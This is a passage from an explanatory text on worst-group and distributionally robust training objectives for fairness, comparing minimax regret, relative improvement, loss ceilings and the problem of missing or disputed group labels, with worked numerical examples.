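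In the speech experiment of Khan and colleagues, the groups were sets of artificial labels, but the choice of objective also changed error rates for real speakers. Portuguese had by far the least training data, 161 hours, and the highest error rate. Its word error rate was 18.9% with equal weights, 20.0% with the pure worst-group objective and 17.7% with a KL penalty added. The objective did not target Portuguese, so these differences are a side effect.

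### A group that is always the hardest

The Spanish recordings illustrate the main objection to minimising worst-group risk. A group may have the highest loss because its outcomes are harder to predict with any model. Training then concentrates weight on that group, which makes predictions worse for the other groups without improving them for that one.

Suppose that 20% of the labels in group A are wrong at random, and 2% of those in group B. Even a model that knows every true answer then has a cross-entropy of about 0.5 in group A and 0.1 in group B. These are the groups' irreducible losses. Suppose also that the groups need slightly different models, so that

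L_A(θ) = 0.5 + θ², L_B(θ) = 0.1 + (θ − 0.6)².

The worst-group risk is lowest at θ = 0, where A's loss is 0.50 and B's is 0.46. Group A is still the worst off, so its weight approaches one under the exponential update. At θ = 0.05, A's loss is 0.5025 and B's is 0.4025. Moving from θ = 0.05 to θ = 0 therefore lowers A's loss by 0.0025 and raises B's by 0.0575, which is 23 times as much.

The smoothed update of Bartelds and colleagues limits this only when α is small. For fixed losses L_k, the weights λ_k settle where λ_k + α is proportional to L_k. If group A has a loss of 0.5 and the other group has a loss of 0.1, A gets a weight of 0.9 when α = 0.1. Once α reaches 0.25, A gets all the weight, as in group DRO.

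The age groups in the clinical study showed a similar pattern. In the largest database, 0.69% of patients aged 18 to 30 died in hospital, compared with 4.08% of those aged 75 to 90. A model that predicts the group's death rate for every patient has a cross-entropy of 0.041 for the younger group and 0.170 for the older one, because the higher death rate makes outcomes more uncertain. Yet models trained to minimise average loss ranked patients by risk about equally well within each group.

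With age groups, group DRO made predictions worse, particularly for younger patients, and did little for the oldest. The variant that did the least harm subtracted a term from each group's loss to account for how uncertain that group's outcomes are. This correction is easy to compute because it needs only each group's death rate, but it doesn't show how much of the remaining uncertainty a better model could remove.

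### Other ways to define the worst-off group

Several proposals compare each group's risk with a baseline for that group. Minimax regret, for example, minimises the largest value of L_k(θ) − L_k*, where L_k* is the lowest risk that any model of the same class achieves for group k. The table applies this and other criteria to groups A and B.

| Criterion | θ | Loss, group A | Loss, group B |
|---|---|---|---|
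| Average loss, with 90% of people in B | 0.54 | 0.79 | 0.10 |
| Worst-group risk | 0 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Minimax regret | 0.30 | 0.59 | 0.19 |
| Relative improvement, with baseline losses of 0.7 and 0.9 | 0.20 | 0.54 | 0.26 |
| Average loss, with a ceiling of 0.6 | 0.32 | 0.60 | 0.18 |

With minimax regret, each group has a loss 0.09 above its own minimum. These minimums are unknown, and estimating them means training a separate model for each group. For a neural network, that is another nonconvex problem, often with little data. If the best model found for group A has a loss of 0.59 instead of the true minimum of 0.50, the extra 0.09 is counted as unavoidable. Minimising the maximum regret then moves θ to 0.375, which raises A's loss to 0.64. A group may therefore lose protection because it has little data. DoReMi's excess loss has the same weakness, since it depends on how well a reference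 model fits each group.

Calling a group's loss "irreducible" can also hide an injustice. Fallah, Jordan and Ulichney (2025) point out in *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* that credit scores predict default less reliably for historically underserved groups. A model that relies on these scores has a high minimum loss for those groups. Regret measures only the loss above that minimum, even though a lender could lower the minimum by collecting better information.

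Han, Banerjee and Sun (2026), in *Maximin Relative Improvement*, object to regret for a different reason. It assumes that a unit of loss matters equally in every group, even if one group has far more to gain than another. They instead maximise the smallest value of

ρ_k(θ) = [L_k(baseline) − L_k(θ)] / [L_k(baseline) − L_k*],

the share of its possible improvement that group k receives. The baseline is a simple default, such as predicting the mean for everyone. They prove that this criterion corresponds to the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, a classical rule for dividing gains between bargainers. It does not change if one group's losses are multiplied by a constant, and it never leaves a group worse off than the baseline.

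In their example, a model predicts the incomes of workers in North Dakota from age. Non-white workers have about ten times as much to gain from a good model as white workers. Minimax regret gives non-white workers 82% of their possible improvement and white workers −74%, so white workers would do better with the baseline. Relative improvement gives both groups 57%.

Whether that is fairer is open to dispute. On a scale where white workers could gain at most 1 unit each on average, non-white workers could gain about 10. Switching from regret to relative improvement raises the average white worker's gain by about 1.3 units and lowers the average non-white worker's by about 2.5. The result also depends on the baseline. In the table, changing the baseline losses to 1.3 for group A and 0.3 for group B would move θ from 0.2 to 0.4 and raise A's loss from 0.54 to 0.66. The criterion also still requires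 L_k*, and its link to bargaining theory requires convexity conditions. Han and colleagues establish these conditions for convex losses and convex classes of predictors, but not for neural networks of a fixed size.

A third proposal avoids estimating L_k* by comparing each group with its own best result so far in training. Chen, Lin and colleagues developed it in November 2026 for the small language model described earlier, where the groups were mathematics, code and instruction following. With raw losses, group DRO eventually devoted the whole training budget to code. Instruction following received almost no training, even though it had fallen furthest below its own best level. Their rule gives extra training to whichever group has fallen furthest below its best.

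This protects a group from losing earlier gains, but not from being served badly throughout. If group A's loss stays at 0.8 from the start, although 0.5 is possible, the rule would instead prioritise a well-served group whose loss had risen from 0.10 to 0.15. That may be acceptable for skills that a model is supposed to retain, but it could overlook demographic groups that the model has never served well.

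The last option is the relaxed objective of Diana and colleagues, which minimises the average loss subject to a ceiling γ on every group's risk. With γ = 0.6 and 90% of people in group B, group A ends at the ceiling and B at 0.18. This approach doesn't require separate models, and a hard group gets no extra weight once its risk is below the ceiling. However, someone must choose γ, and no model can meet a ceiling below 0.5 in this example. A single ceiling also does little to protect the easier group. If 90% of people belonged to A instead, the same ceiling would leave B with a loss of 0.39, which is within the limit but nearly four times B's minimum.

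### Missing and disputed group labels

All these criteria require data on who belongs to which group, which developers often lack. Wang and colleagues note that US rules require lenders to treat applicants fairly without collecting or using data on their race or sex. People also withhold such information. For example, only 14% of teenage users share their complete profiles on Meta.

Leaving out a group can make it worse off than average-loss training would. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026) proves that, for some omitted group, either average-loss training is already optimal for the remaining groups, so group DRO cannot improve on it, or some solution for the remaining groups raises the omitted group's risk.

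The first one-parameter example illustrates the second case. The known groups had risks θ² and (1 − θ)². Average-loss training gave θ = 0.1 and worst-group training gave θ = 0.5. Now suppose there is a third, unrecorded group that is too small to affect the average and has risk (θ + 0.2)². Switching to worst-group training raises its risk from 0.09 to 0.49, making it the worst-off group. The training still appears to have succeeded because the known groups both have a risk of 0.25. If the developer had known about the third group, worst-group training would have given θ = 0.4, with a worst-group risk of 0.36.

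Incomplete records can also hide harm to groups defined by a combination of attributes, such as older Black women. *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (2025) examined a fairness method that adjusts a trained model's decisions. Averaged over all runs, the method lowered accuracy for the worst-off of these groups by 13.3 points. Balanced accuracy, which gives the positive and negative classes equal weight, fell by only 3.2 points, so most of the apparent harm depended on the choice of measure.

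Some methods look for the groups among the examples the model gets wrong. Garg and colleagues send misclassified training examples to a separate branch of the network, which treats them as a hidden group. On CelebA, the method sent 73% of the blond men to such branches, although it had no gender labels. This works best when the network follows a strong shortcut. For example, if the shortcut gives the right answer for 95% of examples, and the network follows it 98% of the time, then 72% of the network's mistakes fall on the other 5%.

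Mislabelled examples weaken the method. If 5% of the labels in the same case were wrong at random, only about 42% of the apparent mistakes would come from the hidden minority. Wang and colleagues warn that with any method that defines the worst-off group by the model's errors, the group may consist mostly of misclassified cases and outliers, and training on it may not help a disadvantaged community.

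Developers can also predict the missing attribute from other data, such as a person's address, but a weak proxy makes the bias look larger or smaller than it is. It may be better to collect labels for a small sample. Last-layer retraining needs group labels only for the held-out data. Idrissi and colleagues' finding suggests that labels are most useful for choosing among trained models, and Hill and colleagues likewise recommend a better-balanced held-out set when labels are expensive.

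Even with complete demographic records, developers must still choose which groups to use. Wang and colleagues cite the Gender Shades study of commercial face-analysis software, which grouped people by skin type because racial categories change over time and between places. For software that detects abusive comments, dialect may matter more than race. Each choice can produce a different worst-off group and therefore a different model. Using every possible grouping at once would create so many groups that the model could perform much worse, and many of the groups would be too small to measure.
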